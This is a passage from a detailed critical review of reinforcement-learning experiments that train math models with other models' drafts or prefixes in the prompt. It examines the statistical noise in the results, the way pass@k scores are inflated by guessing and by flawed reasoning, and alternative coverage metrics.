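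Mismatched-wrong leads at all five checkpoints, not only at step 2,000, where its lead is the second smallest of the five. This strengthens the evidence somewhat, but the checkpoints are not five independent tests, since each is the previous model after training on 200 more problems. Deng chose step 2,000 because the variants as a group did best there on MATH-500. That doesn't favor mismatched-wrong over the others, but choosing a checkpoint by its test score slightly inflates that score. Mismatched-wrong averages 71.2 over the five checkpoints.

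The choice of test problems also adds uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question and reporting the standard error of the differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison, and divides the average difference by that standard error to get a z-score. Deng doesn't give MATH-500 results by question, but invented numbers can illustrate the size of the error. If mismatched-wrong solved 28 problems that no-draft GRPO missed, and missed 22 that no-draft GRPO solved, it would lead by six problems, or 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. A fresh set of 500 similar problems could easily reverse that lead.

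### The comparison with WizardMath

Deng presents 71.98 percent as the highest published result for Mathstral-7B, ahead of WizardMath's 70.9. But Deng's score is on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from the 5,000-problem MATH test used for WizardMath. By chance alone, a model's score on such a sample can easily differ by two points from its score on the full test. Testing Deng's models on the full test wouldn't be fair, because their training problems include many of the other 4,500.

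No-draft GRPO scores 70.82 on MATH-500, almost the same as WizardMath's score. If the comparison shows that a simple recipe can match a complicated one, ordinary GRPO accounts for most of that result.

### Why the other drafts might do worse

Deng offers a separate explanation for each of the other drafts. Besides test scores, the evidence for these explanations is the entropy and length of the learner's rollouts, tracked throughout training.

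In the **matched-correct** condition, the prompt contains the right answer, so the learner can earn the reward by copying it. Suppose eight of 16 rollouts for the divisor problem copy the 12 from the draft, while the other eight work the problem out and three of them get it right. Eleven rollouts are right, so the mean reward is 0.6875. Each copied answer gets an advantage of +0.3125, while the worked-out answers average −0.3125 because five of the eight are wrong. Training therefore favors copying over reasoning. Once all 16 rollouts copy successfully, every advantage is zero, so nothing pushes the learner back toward reasoning.

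The curves support this account well. Entropy falls sharply and the rollouts shrink until they are close to direct copies. At test time there is no answer to copy, and the model scores 18 points below the untrained learner. Hugging Face has no model for this variant, so outsiders would have to retrain it to examine the collapse.

Deng describes an "anchoring trap" in the matched-wrong condition, where the prompt contains a wrong solution to the same problem. The learner keeps most of that solution and changes just enough to get the reward. In the divisor example, it could replace 3 × 2 with 4 × 3 and leave the rest alone. It would then practice repairing solutions instead of finding them, although the test provides no solution to repair.

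This is conjecture. Measuring how much text the rollouts share with their drafts would test it directly, but Deng reports no such measure. The entropy curve doesn't clearly support it, since a learner that stays close to a given text would normally show less variety, and entropy here is higher than in no-draft GRPO. There is also little failure to explain, because matched-wrong trails no-draft GRPO by only 0.46 points at step 2,000, which is within evaluation noise, and leads it by 1.26 at step 2,200. On level 5 problems, it is ahead at four of the five late checkpoints.

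A mismatched-correct prompt contains a correct solution to a different problem. Deng suggests that a correct solution often reveals the problem it answers. For example, a reader who sees 3/8 × 2/7 = 3/28 can guess that the problem was about drawing two red balls without replacement. The learner might then base its reasoning on that problem's solution. Deng also calls wrong solutions more "information-dense" than correct ones.

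The entropy curve for correct drafts fits the first suggestion. It runs below the curve for no-draft GRPO, so correct drafts seem to narrow what the learner writes. But wrong drafts can reveal their questions too. The wrong calculation 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64 still suggests two draws from a bag, and a long solution with one slip near the end reveals almost as much as a correct one. Borrowing from an unrelated solution should also rarely earn reward, so it is unclear why training wouldn't discourage it. Deng did not test how often the learner can infer the hidden question or how much information the drafts contain.

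The comparison between mismatched-correct and mismatched-wrong training is nevertheless the most informative in the experiment. Both use drafts that are equally irrelevant to the problem, but mismatched-correct scores 2.96 points lower. If the gap isn't just chance variation in training, irrelevance alone doesn't explain the benefit of mismatched-wrong training. The errors themselves may be the cause, but wrong solutions may also differ from correct ones in length, tidiness or the difficulty of the problems they come from.

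### The closed-shortcuts hypothesis

Deng suggests that mismatched-wrong succeeds because it removes all these shortcuts. The draft contains no answer to copy, no relevant attempt to repair and no sound solution to borrow from, so the learner's easiest remaining way to earn reward is to solve the problem itself. Deng calls this a working hypothesis and says success may also depend on the draft model's training and the choice of data.

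The hypothesis can explain why mismatched-wrong drafts beat the other drafts, but not why they beat having no draft. In no-draft GRPO, the learner has nothing to copy, repair or borrow, so it already has to reason for itself. Removing the shortcuts that other drafts provide would only bring the learner back to that baseline. If the extra 1.16 points are real, mismatched-wrong drafts must also help the learner in some other way.

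Deng does propose one. The draft is supposed to expose the learner to solutions that it would not otherwise try. Mismatched-wrong has the highest entropy and the longest rollouts throughout training, which is what one would expect if the draft widened the search. The order of the entropy curves also nearly matches the order of the test scores:

| | Highest | | | | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
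| Entropy during training | Mismatched-wrong | Matched-wrong | No-draft GRPO | Mismatched-correct | Matched-correct |
| MATH-500 score | Mismatched-wrong | No-draft GRPO | Matched-wrong | Mismatched-correct | Matched-correct |

(The first two places in the entropy row follow from Deng's description of mismatched-wrong as highest and of both wrong-draft variants as above no-draft GRPO.)

This suggests a simpler explanation, that a draft helps to the extent that it keeps rollouts varied. GRPO gets a training signal only from groups with both right and wrong answers, so more variety could provide more signal. The shortcuts would then matter mainly because they reduce variety. But five training runs can't show that entropy causes the difference in scores, and rollouts could also become more varied because the model's reasoning has become more confused.

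The length curve is harder to interpret. Deng takes the longer rollouts as a sign of "reasoning development". They are unlikely to come from GRPO's bias toward long wrong answers, since Dr. GRPO removes the division that causes it. But the extra length could still come from remarks about the irrelevant draft, or from wrong attempts that run on. Separate lengths for right and wrong rollouts would help distinguish these explanations, as would some examples from training. Both curves also describe the learner with a draft in its prompt, so they don't show whether its outputs remain more varied or longer without one.

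### Controls that would narrow the explanation

The four-way comparison varies whether a draft is correct and whether it was written for the problem being solved. Every draft is mathematical text from one other model, so the comparison can't show which properties of that text matter.

Training with meaningless text of the same length in place of the draft would show whether the draft needs to contain mathematics. If the meaningless text worked as well as a wrong solution, neither the errors nor the draft model's knowledge would be necessary. Other researchers have trained models with such text, though not with this learner and these drafts.

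Shuffled wrong solutions by the learner itself would test, as noted earlier, whether the drafts have to come from another model.

Training makes only one pass, so each problem is paired with one draft whether Deng fixes the pairs in advance or reshuffles the drafts at every step. A new shuffle would still check that the result doesn't depend on one lucky set of pairs, but it would take several passes to show whether a changing draft works better than a fixed one. Giving each of a problem's 16 rollouts a different draft would be a larger change, because differences in reward within the group could then come from the drafts as well as from the learner's choices.

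Several training runs of mismatched-wrong and no-draft GRPO should come before any of these. Otherwise, a one-point difference between two controls would be as hard to interpret as the present one.

### The comparison with eliciting latent knowledge

Deng describes the method as an instance of "eliciting latent knowledge", a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the picture looks normal. The problem is how to train the AI to report what it knows when an answer that merely matches the picture would look just as good to the people training it.

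In both cases, a model has something useful that its ordinary output doesn't show. In Deng's case, this is mathematical ability that is "already present but dormant", and the draft helps bring it out.

The comparison is loose because the obstacles differ. Christiano, Cotra and Xu are concerned with a model that may not truthfully report an answer it has, when people cannot check it. Mathstral-7B has no incentive to hide the answer to a math problem, such as the number of divisors of 72, and a program checks every answer it gives in training. When it fails, it usually has not found the solution. Training it to find solutions more often does not show whether a model's reports are honest.

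The word "dormant" also fits poorly with Deng's claim that the method expands what the learner can solve, because making dormant solutions common is a form of sharpening.

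## Whether the trained model solves problems it could not solve before

Deng argues that mismatched-wrong training lets the learner solve problems it could not solve before, as well as making rare solutions common. The evidence comes from AIME, an American high-school math competition. If the training does let the learner solve new problems, the trained version should stay ahead even when both versions get many samples, whereas if it only makes rare solutions common, the untrained version should catch up, as base models did in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues.

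Deng took 2,048 samples per problem from each model, repeated this with a different seed, and averaged the two results. On AIME 2025 and 2026, the trained model scores higher than the untrained learner at every k up to 1,024. At k = 1,024, it scores 72.60 percent against 58.40 on the 2025 problems and 71.68 against 62.69 on the 2026 problems. Both contests took place after the release of the learner and the draft model, so neither model is likely to have seen the problems.

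With only 30 problems per contest, the two leads of 14.2 and 9.0 points are worth about four problems and three.

### Three contests and two prompts

Deng tested most models with both the training template and Mathstral-7B's own chat format. The first number in each cell is for the template and the second is for the chat format.

| pass@1024, percent | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
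| Mismatched-wrong | 68.28 / 70.36 | 72.60 / 60.92 | 71.68 / 65.73 |
| No-draft GRPO | 72.97 / 63.68 | 66.94 / 65.49 | 61.58 / 63.33 |
| Matched-wrong | 67.75 / 68.61 | 60.33 / 64.62 | 61.20 / 55.15 |
| Mismatched-correct | 69.02 / 64.87 | 69.22 / 68.19 | 60.11 / 59.12 |
| Untrained learner | 66.14 / 72.25 | 64.21 / 58.40 | 55.47 / 62.69 |
| Draft model | 72.65 / – | 67.57 / – | 57.84 / – |

The headline comparison uses the template for the trained model and the chat format for the untrained learner, which is reasonable because each model gets its usual format. But the untrained learner scores higher on AIME 2025 with the template, and against that score the trained model's lead falls from 14.2 points to 8.4. When both models use the chat format, the trained model leads by 2.5 points on AIME 2025 and 3.0 on AIME 2026, each less than one problem.

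In the chat format, mismatched-wrong has the lowest 2025 score of the four trained models and the highest 2026 score. Its 2025 scores in the two formats differ by 11.7 points, equal to most of the headline lead, although Deng describes the formats as giving comparable numbers for any one model.

Some of this is normal for benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on mathematical benchmarks are highly sensitive to prompt formatting, random seeds and sampling settings. Switching the untrained learner from the chat format to the template also raises its score by 5.8 points in 2025 and lowers it by 7.2 in 2026. But RLVR can also tie a model's gains to the training prompt. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes models for questions about images that improved on the training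 template but got worse when the same question was rephrased. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't distinguish better reasoning from better adaptation to one template. A learner that had become able to solve new problems should still solve a good part of them in its native format.

On AIME 2024, mismatched-wrong scores 68.28, below both no-draft GRPO (72.97) and the untrained learner in its chat format (72.25). Deng leaves this contest out of the main claim because it predates both models, and suggests contamination (test problems in the training data) as an unverified explanation for the different result. Contamination could well raise the untrained learner's score, but it is less clear why it would help no-draft GRPO more than mismatched-wrong, since both start from the same learner. Averaged over all three contests with the template, mismatched-wrong leads no-draft GRPO by 70.9 to 67.2, or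 roughly one problem per contest.

The drafts make little difference to single-try accuracy, which depends much less on rare events. With the template, average accuracy across the three contests is 7.3 percent for mismatched-wrong, 7.1 for mismatched-correct, 6.8 for matched-wrong and 6.5 for no-draft GRPO. Mismatched-correct, the weakest of the four on MATH-500, scores higher than mismatched-wrong in two of the three years.

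### What one correct answer in 2,048 is worth

A single correct answer in 2,048 samples gives a pass@1024 of 50 percent. If two are correct, a random half of the samples excludes both about a quarter of the time, so the score is about 75 percent.

| Correct answers out of 2,048 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1, percent | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| pass@1024, percent | 0 | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.8 | 99.9 |

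The first four correct answers account for almost the whole scale. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 2,048 will score 0 in about 37 percent of such tests, 50 in another 37 percent, and 75 or more in the rest.

Deng counts 13 "capability-creation" cases among the 60 problems from 2025 and 2026, meaning problems on which the untrained learner scores 0 and the trained one does not. In one of these, problem 15 of 2025, the score rises from 0 to 84.4 percent. The trained model solved it in two of the first 2,048 samples and four of the second 2,048, which gave scores of 75.0 and 93.8 percent, and 84.4 is their average. Those six correct answers in 4,096 samples account for 2.8 of the 14.2 points by which the trained model leads the untrained one on the 2025 problems.

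Problem 22 of 2026 is one of only two problems that show the reverse. The untrained learner got it right three times in each set of samples and the trained model never did, so the score falls from 87.5 percent to 0. Sampling noise could not plausibly produce thirteen gains and only two losses, so the trained model does reach the right answer on more problems, though how it does so is an open question.

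Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes guessing a serious competitor to reasoning at large k. Imagine a program that ignores the problem and picks one of the 1,000 possible answers uniformly at random. Its chance of at least one hit in 1,024 tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64

So it would score about 64 percent, more than the untrained learner's headline score in either year. With 4,096 tries per problem, it would get the right answer at least once on about 88 of the 90 problems from the three contests. In Deng's tests with that many tries, mismatched-wrong did so on 78 problems, no-draft GRPO on 71, the untrained learner on 68 and the draft model on 66.

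This is only an illustration, because language models don't guess uniformly. They give the same wrong answer when they repeat the same mistake, they favor small numbers and numbers that appear in the problem, and some responses end without a boxed answer. Suppose that half of a model's responses give one particular wrong answer and the rest are spread evenly over the 1,000 possible answers. Its chance of being correct on each try drops to 0.0005, and its pass@1024 drops to 40 percent, which is 24 points below the uniform guesser's score even though neither is better at mathematics.

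A model can therefore score higher on pass@1024 without reasoning better, if it gives more varied answers or boxes an answer more often. Mismatched-wrong had the highest entropy of all the variants in training, so its final answers may also be more varied at test time, but nobody has measured this. Counting the distinct answers each model gives to each problem would be an easy way to check.

### Whether the reasoning was right

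Deng saw the problem and had two other language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, read 239 rollouts with correct final answers. Of these, 174 are all the correct rollouts by the mismatched-wrong model on the 25 problems that it solved and at least one of three other models (the untrained learner, the draft model and no-draft GRPO) did not. The other 65 are all the correct rollouts by those three models on the eight problems that the mismatched-wrong model failed to solve.

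The judges worked independently and didn't know which model had written each rollout. They rated each one as rigorous, mostly valid (with flaws that the argument doesn't depend on), wrong, or not sure. They agreed on 228 of the 239 rollouts, and Deng settled the other 11 with a further run of Claude and manual review. In the end, 231 rollouts (96.7 percent) were judged to have reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, including all 65 by the other models. The remaining eight, all among the 174 by the mismatched-wrong model, were judged valid or nearly so.

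None of those eight is from AIME 2025, the year with the largest lead. Mismatched-wrong reached correct answers to its newly solved problems from that year only by wrong reasoning. One example is Problem 15, which asks for the last three digits of the number of triples of positive integers a, b and c, each at most 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. The published rollout relies on the false claim that x³ and x always leave the same remainder on division by 27, which already fails for x = 2. It then adds up a list of unevenly spaced numbers as if they were evenly spaced. Its last step miscalculates 27 × 545 as 14,735 instead of 14,715, which leads to the correct answer, 735. Without that slip, the rollout would have answered 715 and scored zero.

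The two judges' 95 percent agreement is weak evidence that their verdicts are reliable, because two judges who each rejected 97 percent of rollouts at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. The manual review provides better support, since Gemini matched the human verdict in all seven cases.

The 96.7 percent figure also doesn't describe the trained model's correct answers in general. The check deliberately took problems that at least one model failed in all 4,096 attempts, where lucky answers should make up the largest share of correct ones. The trained model's single-try scores imply roughly 26,750 correct rollouts over the three contests. Only 174 of these, less than 1 percent, have been checked.

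These are the right rollouts to check for the claim about expansion, though, because they include those from any newly solved problem. One problem accounts for 74 of the 174 correct rollouts. The other 24 problems account for 100, an average of 4.2 per problem in 4,096 attempts, while uniform guessing would average 4.1. The match is partly coincidence, but correct answers to these 24 problems are so rare that there is little success to explain.

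Yue and colleagues found valid solutions more often than Deng did when they checked solutions to hard AIME 2024 problems by hand. Of the six problems they could judge, their base model had at least one valid solution for five, and their RL-trained model for four. In Deng's check, the mismatched-wrong model had at least one valid solution for three of 25 problems. The cutoffs for problem difficulty explain much of the difference. Yue and colleagues used problems with a success rate below 5 percent, while most of Deng's have a success rate around 0.1 percent.

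### A problem the trained model did solve

Five of the eight valid rollouts are for problem 8 of AIME 2026: how many positive divisors of 17017¹⁷ leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 12? The contest asks for the last three digits of that number. The untrained learner never gave the right answer in 4,096 attempts, while the mismatched-wrong model gave it 74 times. The solution that Deng prints is sound from start to finish:

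1. Since 17017 = 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, every divisor has the form 17ᵃ × 7ᵇ × 11ᶜ × 13ᵈ, with each exponent between 0 and 17.
2. A number leaves remainder 5 on division by 12 exactly when it leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 and remainder 1 on division by 4.
3. On division by 3, both 17 and 11 leave 2, while 7 and 13 leave 1. The divisor therefore leaves the same remainder as 2ᵃ⁺ᶜ, which is 2 when a + c is odd.
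4. On division by 4, both 7 and 11 leave 3, while 17 and 13 leave 1. The divisor leaves the same remainder as 3ᵇ⁺ᶜ, which is 1 when b + c is even.
5. There are 18 choices for a. Then c must have the opposite parity (9 choices), b must have the same parity as c (9 choices), and d is free (18 choices).
6. The total is 18 × 9 × 9 × 18 = 26,244, so the answer is 244.

A guesser doesn't produce this. The learner after training can do something that it never did in thousands of attempts before.

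The draft, however, doesn't seem to be the cause. No-draft GRPO solved the same problem 157 times, more than twice as often. Deng had Gemini judge both models' correct rollouts on the three problems where mismatched-wrong had produced anything valid:

| Correct rollouts in 4,096 (valid or mostly valid) | Untrained learner | No-draft GRPO | Mismatched-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME I 2024, problem 6 | 0 | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |
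| AIME 2026, problem 8 | 0 | 157 (6) | 74 (5) |
| AIME 2026, problem 19 | 0 | 1 (0) | 1 (1) |

On the problems that Deng picked because the mismatched-wrong model had succeeded there, that model has eight valid rollouts and the no-draft GRPO model has seven. The only success unique to the model trained with drafts is on problem 19, where each model was right once but only the mismatched-wrong rollout was mostly valid. One rollout in 4,096 is too few to show a difference between the two training methods.

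The two models gave the right answer to problem 8 by wrong reasoning 220 times between them, far too often for blind guessing. Deng doesn't describe the errors, but an easy shortcut leads to the right answer. The number 17017¹⁷ has 18⁴ = 104,976 divisors. None is divisible by 2 or 3, so each leaves a remainder of 1, 5, 7 or 11 on division by 12. Anyone who assumes without proof that the four remainders are equally common divides by 4 and gets 26,244. This argument is incomplete, but it is better than a lucky guess. Separating the flawed rollouts that reached the answer by luck from those that relied on a true but unproved assumption would show more about what training changed than labeling them all "wrong".

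### Flawed positives in ordinary training

Right answers from wrong reasoning also earn reward during training. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define flawed positives as rollouts with a correct final answer and at least one logically invalid step. They used a 32-billion-parameter model to check the correct rollouts of three models before any further training, and found that 20 to 40 percent were flawed positives. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of flawed positives stayed at about 30 percent.

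That is far below 96.7 percent, even though their definition is stricter, because they count a rollout with a harmless invalid step as a flawed positive, while Deng's judges could still pass it as mostly valid. The gap is probably due mainly to difficulty, since Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were most common on problems a model seldom gets right. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step and also found a larger flawed share on harder benchmarks. The share was substantially higher under pass@N (their name for pass@k) than when a separate model picked the best of the samples. Flawed positives therefore distort results most when k is large and the benchmark is hard, which is how researchers normally test for expansion.

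Deng's training problems are easier than AIME, so the flawed share during training was probably closer to 30 percent than to 97 percent, though it could still be high on the hardest problems. For example, mismatched-wrong produced five valid solutions and 69 flawed positives in 4,096 attempts at problem 8. At those rates, a group of 16 rollouts on a training problem would contain a valid solution about 2 percent of the time and a flawed positive about 24 percent of the time, so nearly all the reward on that problem would go to flawed reasoning.

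Reinforcing flawed positives, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, isn't always harmful. Ding and colleagues found that penalizing them as much as wrong answers slowed learning at first but led to higher accuracy later. They concluded that flawed positives are useful early on, when the model can't yet produce valid solutions reliably. Their method scores a valid solution +1, a wrong answer −1 and a flawed positive 0. In a group with 12 wrong answers, two valid solutions and two flawed positives, the mean is −0.625, so the flawed positives are above average and training reinforces them. With four wrong answers, eight valid solutions and four flawed positives, the mean is +0.25, so training discourages the flawed ones. The share of flawed positives fell during training, and the model scored higher on AIME 2024 and 2025 than with ordinary RLVR.

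Nobody has combined this with drafts. The combination would be natural to try, because a wrong solution in the prompt readily supplies invalid steps, and the reward in mismatched-wrong training doesn't penalize them if the final answer is right.

### Measures of coverage that check the reasoning

The most direct way to fix pass@k is to count a correct answer only if its reasoning is also valid. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this metric CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer. The formula is otherwise the same as for pass@k.

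This measure gives considerably different results when applied to the counts above, with each model's 4,096 samples pooled. Problem 15 of 2025 drops from 84.4 percent to 0. On problem 8 of 2026, ordinary pass@1024 is practically 100 percent for both trained models, while CoT-Pass@1024 is 76 percent for mismatched-wrong and 82 percent for no-draft GRPO. On problem 19, mismatched-wrong gets 25 percent, all from one rollout, and no-draft GRPO gets 0.

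Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K to defend ordinary RLVR. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by RLVR on about 17,000 problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up in ordinary pass@K, as others had found, but the trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K up to K = 1,024. There was little difference on MATH-500, which the base model could already solve in a few tries, and no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems. The AIME results are good evidence that RLVR without drafts can teach a model to solve hard problems it could not solve before.

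An earlier version of the paper, by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives a reason to expect this. If valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, GRPO will on average give valid rollouts a positive advantage and flawed rollouts a negative one. The condition usually holds, but the result is an average over large groups, and GRPO still reinforces flawed reasoning in a group whose only correct rollout is flawed. In their training run, the valid share of correct answers rose slowly from the first steps, and a substantial fraction of correct answers still had flawed reasoning when the model seemed to have mastered most of the easier training problems.

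The weak point of CoT-Pass@K is the judge. If it wrongly passes one of 4,096 rollouts, the problem's score rises from 0 to 25 percent. Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times, reported results under three voting rules, and read doubtful cases themselves. Judges can also be too strict. Ding and colleagues found that many smaller judges reject solutions for trivial reasons, such as an unsimplified fraction.

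In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that needs no judge. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, weighted by k(1−τ)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 1,024, more than 99 percent of the weight falls on success rates below 0.5 percent, where guessing does well. On one set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, their base model reached a pass@k of 100 percent after 8,192 tries, but its coverage dropped sharply when they required a success rate of just 2.5 percent.

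The same threshold would remove every newly solved problem discussed here, including problem 8, which mismatched-wrong gets right 1.8 percent of the time. Cover@τ therefore excludes rare valid solutions along with lucky ones. It also doesn't assess the reasoning, so a model that reliably takes a bad shortcut to the right answer would pass.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, make a similar correction when measuring the diversity of responses. When they trained models on only eight mathematics problems, a Llama model gave more diverse responses than the Qwen models but improved less on new problems. Once they counted diversity only among responses whose reasoning supported the final answer, Llama's responses were no longer more diverse. The high entropy seen when training with wrong solutions to different problems needs the same test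 before it can count as evidence of useful exploration.

Testing on programming problems would avoid much of the difficulty because, as Yue and colleagues point out, a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Pass@k at large k is therefore better evidence of what a model can solve for code than for AIME problems. Deng's method could be applied to programming, since it needs only problems, a checker and a second model's failed attempts, all of which exist for code.

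## Partial solutions from a weaker model

Shen and colleagues also trained learners on prompts that contained smaller models' text, but the text was the opening of a solution to the same problem the learner had to solve, and the learner had to continue it. Only a fifth of the training prompts included such an opening. The rest contained just the problem, as in testing.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and its math-specialized version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using GRPO on 7,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts per problem. Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B generated the prefixes. Shen and colleagues chose models from other developers so that the solutions would differ in style from the learner's own. Like Deng's drafts, the prefix is context and not a training target.

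### Where the prefix ends

If a prefix is too long, the learner may only have to read off the answer. To choose a cut point, Shen and colleagues split each small-model solution into steps at line breaks and periods. They then ran the untrained learner over the text and recorded how uncertain it was about each next token. The entropy of step sⱼ, which has l tokens, is the average over those tokens:

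H̄(sⱼ) = (1/l) × Σ H(tₖ | all earlier text)

The cut comes after the step L* with the largest drop in entropy to the next step:

L* = argmax over L of [H̄(s_L) − H̄(s_{L+1})]

Here is how that works for the problem of how many divisors 72 has, with invented text and numbers:

| Step | Small model's text | Learner's entropy | Drop to next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let us list the factor pairs of 72. | 0.80 | 0.05 |
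| 2 | The first pair is 1 and 72. | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 3 | The next pair is 2 and 36. | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Then comes 3 and 24. | 0.25 | – |

The largest drop comes after step 2, so the learner receives the first two steps. It can keep listing pairs or switch to the factorization 2³ × 3².

The rule comes from an example in which Qwen2.5-7B processed Gemma's solutions and its own. Its entropy was much higher on Gemma's solutions for the first few steps, and then the gap closed. GRPO training lowered the entropy on both but didn't change this pattern, so Shen and colleagues calculated the cut points only once, before training.

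The paper says the rule starts the learner from high-entropy states, but the formula seems to do the reverse. The prefix keeps the uncertain steps, and the learner takes over at the step where its uncertainty has just fallen. In the example, it reads steps 1 and 2 and starts writing at step 3. The exact cut may not matter much, since random cuts did almost as well.

### Less coverage lost, but none gained

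The scores are averages over six benchmarks: AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023 (another American competition), MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Percent solved | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 27.83 | 51.01 | 62.99 | 72.15 |
| with GRPO | 38.29 | 53.90 | 61.75 | 67.76 |
| with GRPO and LLaMA prefixes | 38.15 | 53.11 | 61.75 | 69.06 |
| with GRPO and Gemma prefixes | 39.01 | 54.03 | 62.66 | 70.71 |
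| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 26.45 | 53.77 | 64.29 | 72.71 |
| with GRPO | 40.08 | 55.91 | 63.72 | 69.30 |
| with GRPO and Gemma prefixes | 40.11 | 56.35 | 65.06 | 71.22 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary GRPO lowers pass@128 by 4.39 points. Training with Gemma prefixes recovers 2.95 of those points, about two-thirds, leaving the model 1.44 points below where it started. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the prefixes recover a little over half of the loss. The abstract's claim of "a substantial expansion of reasoning coverage" is true only in comparison with GRPO, since neither Qwen model ends up with more coverage than it had before training.

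LLaMA prefixes help less. With them, the learner trails ordinary GRPO slightly up to pass@16, draws level at pass@32 and leads only after that.

The loss that the prefixes reduce also occurs in newer models, though it may take more samples to appear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that an RL-trained Qwen3-4B led its base model by 8.4 to 9.5 points up to k = 64 but had no lead at k = 256.

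Guessing distorts these scores less than it distorts Deng's. A program that picked AIME answers at random would score about 12 percent at k = 128, compared with 64 percent at Deng's k = 1,024. Still, Shen and colleagues checked only final answers, so part of the recovered coverage could be correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

### No error bars

Shen and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. In that paper, three GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different seeds reached 39.1, 41.7 and 39.5 percent at pass@128 on AIME, a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If all six of Shen's benchmarks varied that much, independently of one another, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and the difference between two runs' averages would have a standard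 deviation of about 0.8. The real figures may be higher, because a run that does well on one benchmark probably does well on others.

By that standard, the 2.95-point gain from Gemma prefixes is probably real, and the 1.92-point gain on the second learner makes it more believable. The 1.30-point gain from LLaMA prefixes is doubtful.

The differences at pass@1 are also small, all less than one point. For comparison, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO three times and found a standard deviation of 0.81 points in its average score over four mathematics benchmarks. Those scores use one answer per problem, so they are noisier than Shen's, which average over at least 128 answers per problem.

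### Changing the share, the cut and the author

The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, all use Qwen2.5-7B as the learner:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without prefixes | 38.29 | 67.76 |
| Gemma prefixes on 20% of prompts | 39.01 | 70.71 |
| Gemma prefixes on 50% | 39.22 | 67.89 |
| Gemma prefixes on 100% | 38.56 | 68.54 |
| Gemma prefixes, cut at a random step | 38.08 | 70.19 |
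| Qwen2.5-1.5B prefixes | 38.88 | 67.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B prefixes (the learner's own model) | 38.12 | 68.79 |

Raising the share of prompts with a prefix from 20 to 50 percent removes nearly all of the gain at pass@128. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the growing difference between training and testing, since the test prompts have no prefix. If they are right, Deng's method of putting a draft in every prompt may use drafts far too often. Nobody has tried putting wrong drafts for other problems in a fifth of the prompts, an experiment that would take little compute.

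The last two rows are the main evidence that a prefix should come from another model family. Prefixes from the small Qwen model didn't improve coverage, and prefixes from the learner's own model improved it by about a point. But LLaMA prefixes, at 69.06, beat the learner's own by only 0.27 points, so the case for prefixes from another family depends on the Gemma prefixes.

Shen and colleagues also checked the quality of the prefixes. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 200 prefixes from each of the four models, along with the problems and reference answers, and had it sort each prefix into one of four classes: correct guidance, flawed but acceptable guidance, no substantial guidance, or completely incorrect and misleading guidance. Most prefixes from Gemma and LLaMA fell into the last two classes, but they helped more than the Qwen models' prefixes, which were rated better.

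"No substantial guidance" includes openings that only restate the problem, so many of these prefixes contain no mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence about uninformative text than about wrong text. Prefix quality may also matter, because Gemma wrote better prefixes than LLaMA and produced the larger gain. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) found that prefixes of correct solutions can help on hard problems.

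### The unfamiliar-text explanation

Shen and colleagues conclude that a prefix helps because it differs from what the learner would write, and that its correctness matters much less. An unfamiliar prefix makes the learner's continuation less certain, so its rollouts vary more. Some succeed by approaches the learner would otherwise have dropped, and the reward makes those approaches more likely before training narrows the range it uses.

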